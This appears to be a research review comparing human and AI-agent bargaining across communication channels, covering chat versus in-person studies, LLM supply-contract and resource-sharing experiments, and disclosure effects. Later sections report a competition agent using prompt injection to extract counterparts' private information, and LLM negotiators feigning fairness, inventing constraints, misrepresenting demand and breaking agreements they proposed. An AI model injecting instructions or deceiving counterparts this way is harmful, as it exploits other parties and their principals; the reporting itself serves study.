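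The eBay messages carried no voice or face, and replies could take two days. Even such limited communication can therefore help people agree when they could otherwise exchange only numbers. The eBay data don't show whether meeting in person would have helped more.

### A chat window in place of a meeting

Backstrom, Eckel and colleagues (2023), in *Behind the Screens*, compared bargaining in meetings with bargaining by chat in a game without private information. They tested the Coase theorem, which holds that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient agreement whoever holds the rights. The experiment followed a 1982 design by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer. Two people see a list of options, each with a payoff for both of them. One of them, the Controller, may choose an option alone, or the two may agree on an option and a payment between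 them.

In one of the original lists, the Controller can take $11 and leave the other person with nothing. Another option gives the Controller $4 and the other person $10, which is the largest total available. Both gain if they choose this option and the other person pays the Controller between $7 and $10. A payment of $8.50 would split the extra $3 evenly, leaving the Controller with $12.50 and the other person with $1.50. If they divided the $14 equally, the Controller would get $7, giving up $4 of the $11 they could have taken alone.

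Backstrom and colleagues had 192 students bargain in pairs, either face to face or by chat. Some students became Controller at random, while others won the role in a contest and were told they had earned it. Each pair bargained once or twice. Every student made ten decisions, which gave 120 bargains for each of the eight combinations of these conditions. In the table, "nearly equal" means that the final payoffs were within $1 of each other.

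| How people became Controller, and rounds per pair | Efficient, face to face | Efficient, chat | Nearly equal, face to face | Nearly equal, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned, one round | 112 | 78 | 54 | 5 |
| Earned, two rounds | 109 | 84 | 70 | 12 |
| Random, one round | 106 | 70 | 103 | 36 |
| Random, two rounds | 106 | 91 | 97 | 88 |
| **Total out of 480** | **433 (90%)** | **323 (67%)** | **324 (68%)** | **141 (29%)** |

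The medium changed both the size of the gain and who got it. When Controllers had earned the role and met each partner once, 67.5% of them took their own best option when bargaining by chat, compared with 6.7% face to face. Taking that option wasted the extra gain from a deal that could have left both sides better off. One reason for the failures was that people without control asked for too much. In the chat sessions, their first proposals would have left the Controller with, on average, 62% less than they could get alone. By the tenth round this had fallen to 24%, and more pairs reached efficient deals. The gap between the two media narrowed but did not close, except when roles were random and pairs bargained twice, in which case it disappeared by the fifth round.

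Backstrom and colleagues argue that a real preference for fairness would have persisted when people bargained by chat. Because Controllers shared much less by chat, they suspect that Controllers shared in person partly to avoid an awkward confrontation. The experiment does not settle this, because the chat hid the partner's identity as well as their face, and people may care less about someone they know nothing about. Which medium is better also depends on a person's role, since a Controller who wants more money does better by chat, while the other person would much rather meet in person.

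### Choosing whether to bargain at all

Participants in both of Backstrom and colleagues' groups had to bargain. Outside a laboratory, someone who dreads haggling can just pay the asking price. In *Confrontation Costs in Negotiations*, Gago (2020) therefore let one member of each pair decide whether to negotiate. Each pair had three minutes to split €20, or €16 in one round. If they did not agree, or never negotiated, each person received a fixed sum, and the two sums added up to €3 or €6 less than the amount on offer. The person who chose could not lose money by negotiating and could not save time by refusing, since everyone waited out the three minutes. A refusal therefore suggests that bargaining had some other drawback for that person.

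Half the pairs would meet at a table and half would use chat. Gago put the partner's photograph on the chat screen, so knowing what the partner looked like could not by itself explain a difference between the media. The results below come from 98 people, who each made the choice for four rounds before any talks began.

| | Face to face | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to bargain | 30% | 19% |
| Agreed, if they bargained | 95% | 85% |
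| Agreed, out of all possible bargains | 66% | 68% |

Among people who agreed to talk, meetings produced more agreements than chat, which is the familiar result. But more people refused to meet than to chat, and the two effects cancelled out. Gago concludes that chat was better overall for those who chose, because they earned as much and suffered less discomfort.

That conclusion depends on the stakes. When the gain was €3, people declined 36% of meetings and 22% of chats. When it was €6, they declined 10% of each, and pairs agreed in 85% of possible meetings and 72% of possible chats. The sample is small enough that this difference in agreement could be due to chance. Weighted by gain, agreements realised about 70% of the available surplus in meetings and 68% in chat. Dread of confrontation may therefore prevent many small bargains without deterring people from large ones.

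To separate discomfort from doubts about winning, Gago ran a second version in which the person who chose whether to bargain also had the final say over the split. These people could secure a profit by agreeing to bargain, yet they declined about a fifth of the time. In the €3 rounds they declined meetings more often than chats, though the evidence for this difference was weak. Those who bargained kept an average of €14.65 by chat and €13.61 in person. People who scored high on a standard test of conflict avoidance declined more often. These results support the explanation that Backstrom and colleagues proposed for the sharing they saw in person, and Gago's use of photographs makes anonymity a less likely cause.

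### When seeing and hearing help

If meetings build trust between some people and put pressure on others, the average effect of a medium will depend on who is bargaining. Diermeier, Swaab and colleagues (2012) based a general explanation on this idea in *The communication orientation model*. They combined earlier studies in one meta-analysis of negotiations and another of group decisions, and examined whether people could see each other, hear each other and respond immediately. They then grouped the results by whether people arrived with a cooperative, neutral or uncooperative attitude.

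These features improved outcomes for neutral people, made no difference to people who were already cooperative, and worsened outcomes for the uncooperative. Kellogg Insight's *Sight Over Sound* (2011) explains the pattern by how people use the extra cues. Strangers use them to build rapport and decide whether to share information. People who trust each other already assume good intentions, so they don't need the cues. People who have a history of hostility or are out for personal gain see aggression and respond with more of it. The researchers therefore advise parties in tense talks to restrict contact and bring in a mediator.

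The benefit to neutral people was also smaller in East Asian cultures than in Western ones. Diermeier and colleagues had predicted this because they thought people in East Asia were more inclined to cooperate from the start.

The experiments above fit this model only in part. Gago's pairs were strangers, and those who bargained agreed more often in person, as the model predicts for neutral people, but the model doesn't cover people who refuse to meet. In Backstrom and colleagues' experiment, chat worked as well as meeting in person when roles were random and pairs bargained twice. The model can explain this if the second round made people more cooperative. The Controllers who had earned their role are harder to explain. They behaved selfishly by chat, and if they came with an uncooperative attitude, meeting in person should have made matters worse, but it raised efficiency from 65% to 93%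 in the one-round bargains. A defender of the model could argue that these Controllers were neutral, but neither experiment measured attitudes beforehand, and without such a measure almost any result can be made to fit.

Raveendhran, Kim and Ryu (2022) pose a more direct challenge. They compared video with text chat in two experiments. People could reply at once in both media, so the two differed in richness but not speed. Contrary to their predictions, video did not significantly improve negotiation results, even when the parties needed to cooperate to do well. They suggest that digital media mainly affect how people perceive a negotiation. If so, meeting in person may help because of something that video does not reproduce, or earlier studies may have attributed the benefit of quick replies to sight and sound.

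Other studies also disagree about how much the medium matters. In the studies that Backstrom and colleagues review, groups trying to form a coalition reached efficient outcomes 70% of the time in person and 11% by computer. Another experiment found that talk had its full effect on cooperation only when people could see each other, in person or by video. But Rachel Croson found no loss of efficiency when people negotiated by computer over several issues, and their agreements were more equal than those made in person. Young adults in a Facebook group chat cooperated as well as those who met in person. Olivier Bochet, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman compared three channels in a game where people contribute to a shared fund. Cooperation was high both face to face and in a chat room, but not when people could exchange only numbers. Together with the eBay study, this suggests that letting people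 use words instead of only numbers can matter more than letting them talk face to face instead of in writing.

### Which mechanisms could carry over to AI agents

An agent that bargains in text has no face to read and cannot see its counterpart's. It also has no obvious equivalent of embarrassment, which seems to explain much of the sharing in person and many of the bargains that people avoided. A language model may still imitate how people write when they are reluctant to refuse, since it learned from their writing, but experiments on models would have to show whether it gives way as people do. Gago's participants declined 19% of bargains even by chat. Delegation might recover some of those deals, because a principal who sends an agent need not face anybody and so may feel less embarrassment.

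On eBay, people wrote messages in only a small share of bargains, mostly where the price made it worthwhile. A seller may have taken the trouble to write one to show real interest. An AI agent can attach a paragraph to every offer with almost no effort, so the other side learns little from the fact that it sent a message. The estimated benefit of messages on eBay comes from bargains in which someone thought a message was worth writing, and it might not hold if everyone sent one.

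Disclosure and reciprocity don't require the parties to see or hear each other, so honest agents could use them in text. Agents could also learn conventions, as the eBay sellers did, but only if they remembered earlier deals or their developer trained them on earlier bargains. An agent's instructions can make it cooperative or hostile before the first message arrives. Diermeier and colleagues' model suggests that the same channel could then help one pair of agents and harm another. Researchers can test this by varying the instructions and the channel together.

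The human mechanisms apply directly to talks between AI developers, although students dividing a few dollars are very different from executives who answer to boards and investors. Developers also expect to deal with each other again. In Backstrom and colleagues' experiment, repeated dealings closed the gap between chat and meetings only when chance had decided who held control. Participants who won control in a contest believed they had earned it, and they conceded far less by chat than in person. A leading developer probably also believes that it earned its lead.

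## Free text compared with bare offers in bargaining between AI agents

On eBay, some negotiations avoided breaking down because people could send a short message with an offer. AI agents may need messages less, because they can exchange offers in seconds at almost no cost, and each offer reveals something about what its sender wants. Messages can change the outcome only if they convey something that the offers don't, or if they make the other side respond differently to the same offers. An experimenter can test whether they do by running the same negotiation with and without messages.

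### Agents that had to invent a language

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues had two small neural networks that knew no language divide up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew only its own value for one item of each kind, from 0 to 10. They took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The number of turns varied randomly between 4 and 10 so that neither agent could exploit knowing which turn was the last.

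The agents learned by trial and error, repeating whatever earned them more reward. Selfish agents were rewarded for the value of their own items, and prosocial agents for the total value that both agents received. On the proposal channel, each agent saw the other's proposed divisions, which were binding. On the symbol channel, it saw only strings of arbitrary symbols, so it had to accept a proposal without seeing what it would get. Other pairs had both channels or neither. The table gives the range for the middle half of games, as a share of the highest possible total value.

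| Channel | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 81–95% | 89–100% |
| Symbols only | 61–94% | 100% |
| Both | 81–95% | 88–100% |
| Neither | 62–97% | 93–100% |

Selfish agents learned to haggle when they could see each other's proposals. In one game with five peppers, five cherries and a strawberry, both agents valued peppers at 8, but the first valued cherries at 7 and the second at 3. The first kept asking for four cherries, and the second cut its demand from two cherries to one. This last proposal was worth 37 to the first agent and 35 to the second, a total of 72 out of a possible 77. The agents came this close to the maximum without describing their preferences, because their demands revealed enough about what each valued.

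Selfish agents did no better with symbols alone than with no communication, averaging 75% of the maximum with symbols and 77% without. They mostly sent one symbol over and over, and took turns getting all the items. This resembles a babbling equilibrium, since nothing tied an agent's symbols to its hidden proposal, so the other agent had no reason to believe them.

Cao and colleagues attribute the agents' failure to communicate to their conflict of interest, citing Crawford and Sobel's model. But in that model, rough messages can still convey information when the conflict is mild, so the model alone doesn't explain why the agents conveyed nothing. The agents also had to learn from scratch what the symbols meant, which is hard when the other side has reason to mislead. They had no memory of earlier games, so neither could punish a lie. Selfish pairs with both channels did about as well as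 pairs with proposals alone, which suggests that the symbols added nothing once the agents could see real offers.

Prosocial agents had no reason to lie, and they did give the symbols meaning. In one game, the first agent valued the only strawberry at 9 and the second valued it at 10. The first planned to keep it but gave it up after receiving the second's symbols, which raised their total from 72 to the maximum of 73. To check whether the symbols carried information, Cao and colleagues trained another program to guess the agents' private values from them. Its guesses were right 81% of the time for the second agent's values, compared with 20% by chance, but only 26% of the time for the first agent's. The second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener, although the rules didn't assign these roles. For selfish pairs, the guesses were little better than chance for either agent.

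The symbols raised the prosocial average from 95% to 99%, which left almost no room for a larger effect. With proposals alone, the average was 93%, slightly lower than with no communication. But when prosocial agents always had the full ten turns, they did better with proposals than with no communication, apparently because they had started to use the proposals as a code, as bridge players do when they bid to tell a partner what they hold. A channel built for offers can therefore carry other information if the parties have enough turns and a reason to be honest.

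### The same supply contract with and without text

Language models already share a language, so they don't need to invent one. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu had nine models bargain over a supply contract, each against a copy of itself. The nine were a flagship, a mid-tier model and an earlier-generation baseline from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

In the game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. The contract sets a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40, and the seller thinks each equally likely. The quantity determines the expected surplus, which the payment divides between the two sides. Expected surplus is highest when the quantity equals average demand, reaching about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low.

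The sides alternated offers for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Liang and Xu varied the level of demand, which side opened, and how quickly each side's profit shrank with delay. They ran each combination 15 times, for a total of 2,160 negotiations in which the agents could attach a short message to every offer. They then ran another 2,160 in which the agents exchanged only numbers and acceptances or rejections.

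Without text, the agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%. The share of available surplus that the agents realised, ignoring the cost of delay, fell from 95.4% to 92.8%, and the average negotiation lengthened from 2.98 rounds to 3.15. With this many negotiations, none of these differences is likely to be due to chance. With or without text, the agents took far longer than the theoretical benchmark, in which rational agents agree after 1.25 rounds on average. The table's last two columns divide the surplus realised by the agreement rate, which gives the average share realised when agents reached a deal.

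| Models | Agreement, text | Agreement, offers only | Surplus, text | Surplus, offers only | Surplus per deal, text | Surplus per deal, offers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% | 100% | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 92.5% | 96.5% | 93.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 90.6% | 91.0% | 87.7% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| **All** | **98.9%** | **96.4%** | **95.4%** | **92.8%** | **96.5%** | **96.3%** |

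Overall, text helped agents reach deals but made almost no difference to how much a deal was worth. Without text, impasses roughly tripled, from 24 to about 78. They were very rare with text because both sides always gained from a reasonable contract and had no alternative to a deal. The baseline models made fewer deals without text, but those deals were better on average, so some of the agreements that text helped them reach may have been poor ones.

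The effect also came mostly from two of the nine models. Without text, GPT-4o-mini lost 9.9 percentage points of surplus and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B lost 10.4, together accounting for almost 90% of the average fall. The other seven models averaged 96.9% with text and 96.5% without it.

### Who gains from the words

Text had larger effects on how some models divided the surplus. The buyer's average share across all nine models was nearly the same with text (53.5%) as without it (54.8%), because shifts in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

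| Model | Buyer's share, text | Buyer's share, offers only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 64.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 53.9% | 50.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 51.4% | 45.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.8% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.7% | 50.0% |

Removing text moved surplus towards the buyer when GPT-5-mini or GPT-4o-mini played both sides, and towards the seller when Gemini-3-Flash or Gemini-3-Pro did. The changes for the other five models were too small or too variable to distinguish from chance. The change for Gemini-3-Pro could be chance too, because a difference that large would arise by chance alone about 3% of the time in any one comparison, and there were nine comparisons.

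Liang and Xu conclude that the two OpenAI models' sellers negotiate more effectively with language. But each model played against itself, so the results could equally mean that its buyers were too easy to persuade. GPT-4o-mini's results are especially hard to interpret. In the runs with text, about a third of its buyers accepted contracts that lost them money, so part of its shift may come from arithmetic mistakes.

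The large differences between providers remained when agents could exchange only bare offers. Qwen3-Max gave its buyers over 90% of the surplus with or without free text, and GPT-5.2 favoured its sellers in both cases. These tendencies must therefore come partly from how the models choose and judge numbers. For most models, the patience set in the agents' instructions also mattered more than text did. Across all nine models, the buyer's share ranged from 40% when the buyer was the impatient side to 71% when the seller was.

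Liang and Xu also paired flagship models from different providers, but tested these pairs only with free text. A firm whose agent faces another company's model therefore can't tell from these results whether it would gain by insisting on bare offers.

### How an order reveals private information

Because the seller did not know demand, the parties could have lost much of the surplus. If they had always settled on 60 units, halfway between the two best orders, they would have realised 83% of the surplus when demand was high and 62% when it was low. Flagship models averaged 98% without text, which they could do only by matching most orders to demand. Numerical offers alone must therefore have been enough to convey what the buyer knew about demand.

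In the runs with text, buyers who opened asked for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, so the seller already had a good idea of demand from the first order. Sellers who opened proposed 60.5 units on average, and the buyer could then correct that figure in its reply.

An order is also harder to fake than a statement. Suppose the parties split the surplus evenly. A buyer with high demand who orders 80 units gains $1,080. If the buyer pretends that demand is low, they order 40 units and pay $1,680, which covers the seller's costs of $1,200 and half of the $960 surplus that a low-demand buyer would create. They resell the 40 units for $2,400 and gain only $720. The lie costs them $360 because they give up sales to make it convincing. Lying would be more profitable only if the buyer expected to get less than about a fifth of the surplus.

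Most agents split the surplus more evenly than that, which may be one reason their buyers seldom lied about demand. Liang and Xu had another language model classify the messages. Buyers revealed their demand truthfully, directly or by implication, in about half their turns and said nothing informative about it in most of the rest. They misrepresented it in 4.0% of turns when it was high and 1.4% when it was low. So the messages were informative, but they mostly repeated what the order had already shown.

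The agents were less candid about their motives. In 56.5% of the 13,023 turns the classifier examined, an agent appealed to fairness while its private reasoning concerned only its own gain. Agents concealed how profitable a deal would be for them in 14.1% of turns and invented a constraint in 9.4%. Liang and Xu treat these figures as exploratory because people did not validate the classifier's labels. If the figures are roughly right, agents wrote much of the text to influence the division, and removing the text also had its most varied effects on the division.

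### When informative messages make an agent worse off

When two copies of a language model negotiate a supply contract, each can both persuade and be persuaded, and the TERMS-Bench tests separate these two effects. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each of 13 models bargain over a single price with a simulated counterpart in 1,800 negotiations. The simulator first chose its price, or decided to accept or leave, and a language model, GPT-5.2, then put that decision into words. Whether the simulator accepted an offer depended on the price, its own urgency, the time left and how the agent had been conceding. The agent could therefore learn from the simulator's messages but could not get a better price through persuasive wording.

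The simulator had a hidden reservation price, a hidden degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Four of its six types formed the core of the test. They varied both in whether they responded mainly to the agent's recent behaviour or to their own hidden characteristics, and in whether the tone of their messages reflected their stance or revealed little about it. The other two types were stress tests, one with erratic prices and weak cues and one that bargained hard and wrote to apply pressure.

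All 13 models took a smaller share of the surplus when the messages were informative, although a perfectly rational agent could not lose from the extra information because it could always ignore it. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and was statistically significant for nine models. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure made them behave erratically, but the comparison shows only that informative messages went with worse results. When the researchers used price data for 831 real Amazon products, the loss shrank for all 11 models they retested, perhaps because the agents could rely more on a known reference price and less on the other side's tone.

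Another of their tests suggests that agents have trouble using hints at all. At each turn, the researchers gave the agent accurate probabilities for each possible combination of the counterpart's hidden characteristics, based on everything that had happened so far. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's results and those of the best strategy against the simulator, and it made GPT-4o-mini's results slightly worse. Telling Claude Opus 4.7 the counterpart's actual characteristics closed the gap completely. The difference matters for channel design because tone and phrasing usually give the receiver only probabilities.

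### Warmth in a negotiation competition

The results so far suggest that free text helps weak models modestly and poses a slight risk to strong ones, but a much larger set of negotiations seems to point the other way. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited people to write instructions for a bargaining agent, then had every agent negotiate with every other. The agents negotiated the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. The rental and the job involved several issues, so both parties could gain by conceding on what mattered less to them. The 2025 analysis covers about 120,000 negotiations between agents from 253 participants, and Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, puts the published version's total at more than 180,000.

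Vaccaro and colleagues had a language model score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness, empathy and an understanding of the other side's needs. Agents with warmer instructions reached deals more often in all three scenarios. In the rental and job negotiations they also earned more and created more total value, because they avoided impasses. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and warmth had no clear link with total value. Dominant agents claimed more when they did reach a deal.

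This is stronger evidence about the effect of warm instructions than about the effect of warm words. Participants wrote their own instructions, and someone who writes "be empathetic" may also tell the agent to make generous concessions, while someone who writes "be ruthless" may tell it to walk away early. Either of these added instructions could change the agreement rate even if the agents exchanged only numbers. The analysis controlled for dominance but not for how far each agent was told to concede. To isolate the effect of the words, an experimenter would have to keep the sequence of offers fixed and change only the tone of the messages.

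The competition also did not compare channels, since every agent could write freely. Liang and Xu did switch the text off, so their smaller effect is better evidence of what text contributes, at least in their game. In both sets of results, the benefit came mainly from fewer impasses, with little or no average improvement in the deals themselves. Every agent in the competition ran on GPT-4o-mini, one of the two models that lost most in Liang and Xu's game when they could not write, so a competition between flagship models might find a weaker link between warmth and agreement.

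The games also differed in how much an agent lost by leaving. Liang and Xu's agents got nothing without a deal, and nearly all of them agreed whatever the channel, so warmth could hardly have raised the agreement rate further. The competition's instructions reminded agents that they could walk away. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

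### What an offer cannot carry

These findings conflict largely because offers revealed more in some games than in others. In the supply contract, the buyer had one piece of private information, and the quantity revealed it. Text could then add little except encouragement to accept, which mattered for weaker models. In a negotiation over rent, deposit, lease length and repairs, by contrast, a rejected package doesn't show which term caused the problem. A tenant's agent could reveal that by changing one term at a time, as Cao and colleagues' agents did with fruit, but stating it in a sentence would be quicker. This fits Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's finding that talk can help more when there is more to settle than one price.

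Text should therefore be more valuable when agents have more issues to settle and fewer turns to settle them. This is still a prediction, because none of these experiments varied the number of issues and the channel together. It also depends on agents being honest, and a tenant can gain by exaggerating how much every term matters. A channel with room for more information may still carry none, as with the selfish agents that shared only symbols.

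Free text can carry harmful messages that a bare offer cannot. One of the agents that claimed the most value in the competition used prompt injection, which means writing a message that the receiving model treats as an instruction. According to Walsh, the agent tried to get its counterparts to disclose their private information. A person would probably recognise such a request as improper, but developers train language models to follow instructions, and an instruction can arrive in the same text as an offer.

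An offer-only channel blocks this attack, because a quantity and a payment can't contain an instruction. Flagship models negotiating a simple contract may lose little without text. In Liang and Xu's game, removing it reduced surplus by 0.6 percentage points and lost no deals. The loss is greater for a principal whose agent must settle many terms with a stranger in a few turns. That principal may do better to keep text and withhold any secret the agent doesn't need.

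## What agents know about each other and why they still miss the best agreement

A tenant's agent that never reveals which term matters most to it may miss a deal that suits both sides. If agents miss good agreements mainly because they don't know each other's priorities, telling each side what the other wants should prevent most of the losses. An experimenter can test this by writing one agent's private information into the other's instructions before they bargain. A disclosure policy is the rule for what each agent learns about the others, and how precisely.

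### A shared pool and private projects

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had two agents buy resources such as wood, stone and gold from a shared pool. Each agent had a budget of $18 a round and three private projects, which turned particular resources into points. In each of four rounds, the agents could send up to five messages each before placing their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, both scored nothing. They then saw each other's orders but not each other's scores. Each agent was told to maximise its own points.

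In one scenario, the pool contains ten stone. The first agent's best project turns three stone into 9 points. The second agent can turn three stone and one wood into 9 points, or two stone into 4. Either agent could score 27 points with the pool to itself, but together they have only enough stone to run the 9-point projects three times.

| Stone for the first and second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points | Total |
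|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 0 | 27 | 2 | 29 |
| 5 and 5 | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| 3 and 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| 0 and 9 | 2 | 27 | 29 |

An equal split is wasteful here, because the first agent can't use its last two stone and the second could gain 5 more points from them. The highest joint score is 29, but reaching it leaves one agent with only 2 points, which come from other resources. Over several rounds, the agents could take turns and average 14.5 points each, more than either gets from an equal split.

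Yao and colleagues measured how compatible the agents' goals were by dividing the highest joint score by the sum of the scores each could reach alone. In this scenario the ratio is 29/54, or 0.54. They tested ratios of about 0.5, 0.8 and 1. At a ratio of 1, both agents can reach their own best score in the same round, but only if they choose plans that fit within the supply.

The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, and each model was paired with both of the others and with a copy of itself. They played 720 games, with 2,880 rounds in total. Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that each model had solved alone on its first attempt when it could see both agents' projects, so difficulty with the calculation should explain few of the failures.

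### Talking compared with ordering in silence

To measure the effect of communication, Yao and colleagues also had copies of each model place their orders without exchanging messages. The table gives averages across the three models.

| Conflict between goals | Share of highest joint score, silent | Share of highest joint score, talk | Rounds that exceeded supply, silent | Rounds that exceeded supply, talk |
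|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (0.5) | 18.0% | 63.2% | 78.2% | 30.5% |
| Moderate (0.8) | 29.0% | 75.3% | 67.0% | 18.8% |
| None (1) | 56.8% | 87.2% | 38.5% | 8.8% |

These gains are far larger than the 2.6 percentage points of surplus that free text added in Liang and Xu's supply contract. But Liang and Xu's agents could exchange offers even without text, while silent agents in the resource game had to order knowing only the previous rounds' orders. Exchanging proposals without any other text might also have prevented much of the over-ordering, so the experiment shows that communicating before acting helps, but not that words help more than numbers.

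Copies that could talk still often missed the highest joint score. They reached it in 33.0% of rounds under strong conflict and 70.2% when their goals were compatible. The misses with compatible goals are more revealing, because neither agent had to give anything up.

### Revealing every project

Yao and colleagues tested whether missing information caused the remaining gap. They ran another 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, listing both agents' projects in each agent's instructions and letting the agents talk as before. If missing information was the cause, this should have closed the gap.

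| Measure | Projects private | Projects revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of highest joint score | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds that exceeded supply | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Rounds that reached the highest joint score | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Rounds with an equal split that fell short of it | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Improvable orders that agents repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Rounds in which agents misunderstood the situation or each other | 37.5% | 1.0% |
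| Rounds in which an agent dropped a public commitment | 14.8% | 13.8% |

Disclosure cleared up nearly all the misunderstandings and prevented some of the rounds in which both agents scored nothing, which raised the average score. It did not help the agents find the best plan more often. They settled on a workable plan early and kept it, even when a better one was available.

Missing information may explain some of the remaining gap. In 12 further games, Yao and colleagues also revealed each agent's reward function, and the agents reached the highest joint score in 64.6% of rounds. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because an agent can't work out which plan has the highest joint score without knowing what the other's projects are worth.

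Self-interest may also help explain why agents miss the best agreement. In the scenario with ten stone, an agent that understood everything could still refuse a plan that gave it 2 points. An agreement that gave it 9 points and the other agent 18 would miss the highest joint score but would still be efficient, because no other plan would make one agent better off without making the other worse off. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not fully separate misunderstanding from rational self-interest. Self-interest is a much weaker explanation when goals are compatible, because both agents can get their best score at once. Disclosure did not help in that case either, and the proportion of rounds with the highest joint score fell from 69.4% to 64.4%.

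### Grounding

People in conversation work together to check that they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. They repeat a figure, ask what somebody meant, or say "right" before moving on. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan called this grounding. Yao and colleagues argue that agents do it badly. The researchers calculate that their game needs at least three messages: one agent describes its needs, the other proposes a division that suits both, and the first confirms it. The agents could exchange ten, so they had enough messages to do this.

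One failure was anchoring, or staying too close to an early figure or plan. Agents almost never repeated their orders after exceeding the supply, but they did so 29.2% of the time when a round had gone passably and they could have done better. That rate was 40.7% for agents that kept the same partner and 15.9% when Yao and colleagues wiped one agent's memory after each round, so a shared history can lead agents to stick with a mediocre plan.

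Early proposals had a similar effect. In 12.9% of rounds, an agent told the other how much to take, usually in its first message, before it could know what the other needed. Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44% of these proposals and GPT-5 mini accepted 21%. People also often accept the first tolerable suggestion to save effort, but here accepting early cut short the exchange of information that might have produced a better plan.

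Agents also fell back on equal splits. They ordered the same quantity of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and 48.8% of those rounds missed the highest joint score. About 48% of all rounds missed it too, so this doesn't show that equal splits were especially harmful. Better evidence comes from the disclosure experiment, where poor equal splits fell by two-thirds when agents could see how different their needs were. This suggests that in many of those cases, agents had split the resource equally instead of asking what the other needed.

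In the most striking failure, agents broke agreements they had proposed themselves. In one round, an agent proposed to take two stone and eight wood and leave eight stone and two wood for GPT-5 mini, which accepted and ordered its share. The first agent then noticed that ten wood would let it run its best project twice, and ordered ten. Together they had ordered twelve wood from a supply of ten, so both scored nothing. In another game, an agent proposed taking six of the ten stone, but after its partner committed to the other four, it announced that it would take all ten.

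Yao and colleagues had language models label every round to find out how common dropped commitments were. The labels matched human judgements reasonably well in a sample of 40 rounds. The models found a dropped commitment in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of the rounds that exceeded the supply.

In theory, cheap talk should work here. If an agreement uses up the supply and the other agent keeps to it, taking more of a resource than agreed can only bring the score to zero. A promise to take eight wood is therefore self-committing in Farrell and Rabin's sense, because an agent that expects to be believed does best to keep it. Some agents may have taken more anyway, gambling that their partner would order less than it had said. Yao and colleagues think others failed to connect the figures they had agreed on with the order they were about to place. Disclosure made almost no difference to how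 often this happened, presumably because the agent already had the information it needed in the conversation. A binding contract would address the problem more directly.

Agents did better with agreements that left little to remember, such as one agent taking all the glass and the other all the rubies. According to the labelling, they divided the resources into separate domains like this in 43.9% of the rounds that reached the highest joint score, and in 7.9% of the rounds that fell short of it without exceeding the supply. This is only a correlation, and some scenarios must have suited such a division better than others.

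Instructions to communicate better had mixed effects. In 20 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 under strong conflict, Yao and colleagues told both agents to start by sharing their projects. The proportion of rounds with the highest joint score rose from 20.7% to 28.8%. When they instead told the agents to reason about each other's goals, the proportion fell to 16.3%.

### Finding a good trade and capturing its gains

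In the resource game, disclosure had little effect on how often agents found the best plan. In other markets it can reduce the total gain, because an agent that knows what the other would accept can demand more. Erdogan and colleagues studied this with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, each bargaining mainly with copies of itself. They used three levels of disclosure. At the lowest, an agent knew only its own values or costs. At the coarse level, it also had a summary, such as which resource the other agent preferred. At the full level, it had the exact figures.

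In the trading game, two agents bartered two resources, X and Y, over up to eight messages. In one of the 90 markets, agent A owns two units of X and one of Y, while agent B owns one of X and two of Y. A values each X at 45 and each Y at 55, while B values each X at 95 and each Y at 5. If A trades both of its X for both of B's Y, A gains 20 and B gains 180, the largest possible combined gain.

If A knows only that B prefers X to Y, it can be sure that B would gain from swapping equal quantities, but not that B would give two Y for one X. If A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still gain 85 from giving two Y for one X, while A's own gain would rise from 20 to 65. But the total gain would fall from 200 to 150, because A would keep one X that B values more. Since the agents have no money, A can get a larger share only by making the trade less efficient. If B could pay, A could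 hand over both X and charge for them.

Erdogan and colleagues compared the best offer that either agent made with the agents' final outcome. Exact information can improve the offers while widening the gap between the best offer and the final deal. For GPT-6 Sol, moving from coarse to full disclosure lowered the agents' total gain from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum. In markets where the second agent had more opportunity to increase its own gain by reducing the total, the number of counteroffers that did this rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total, while the first agent's fell by 22.5.

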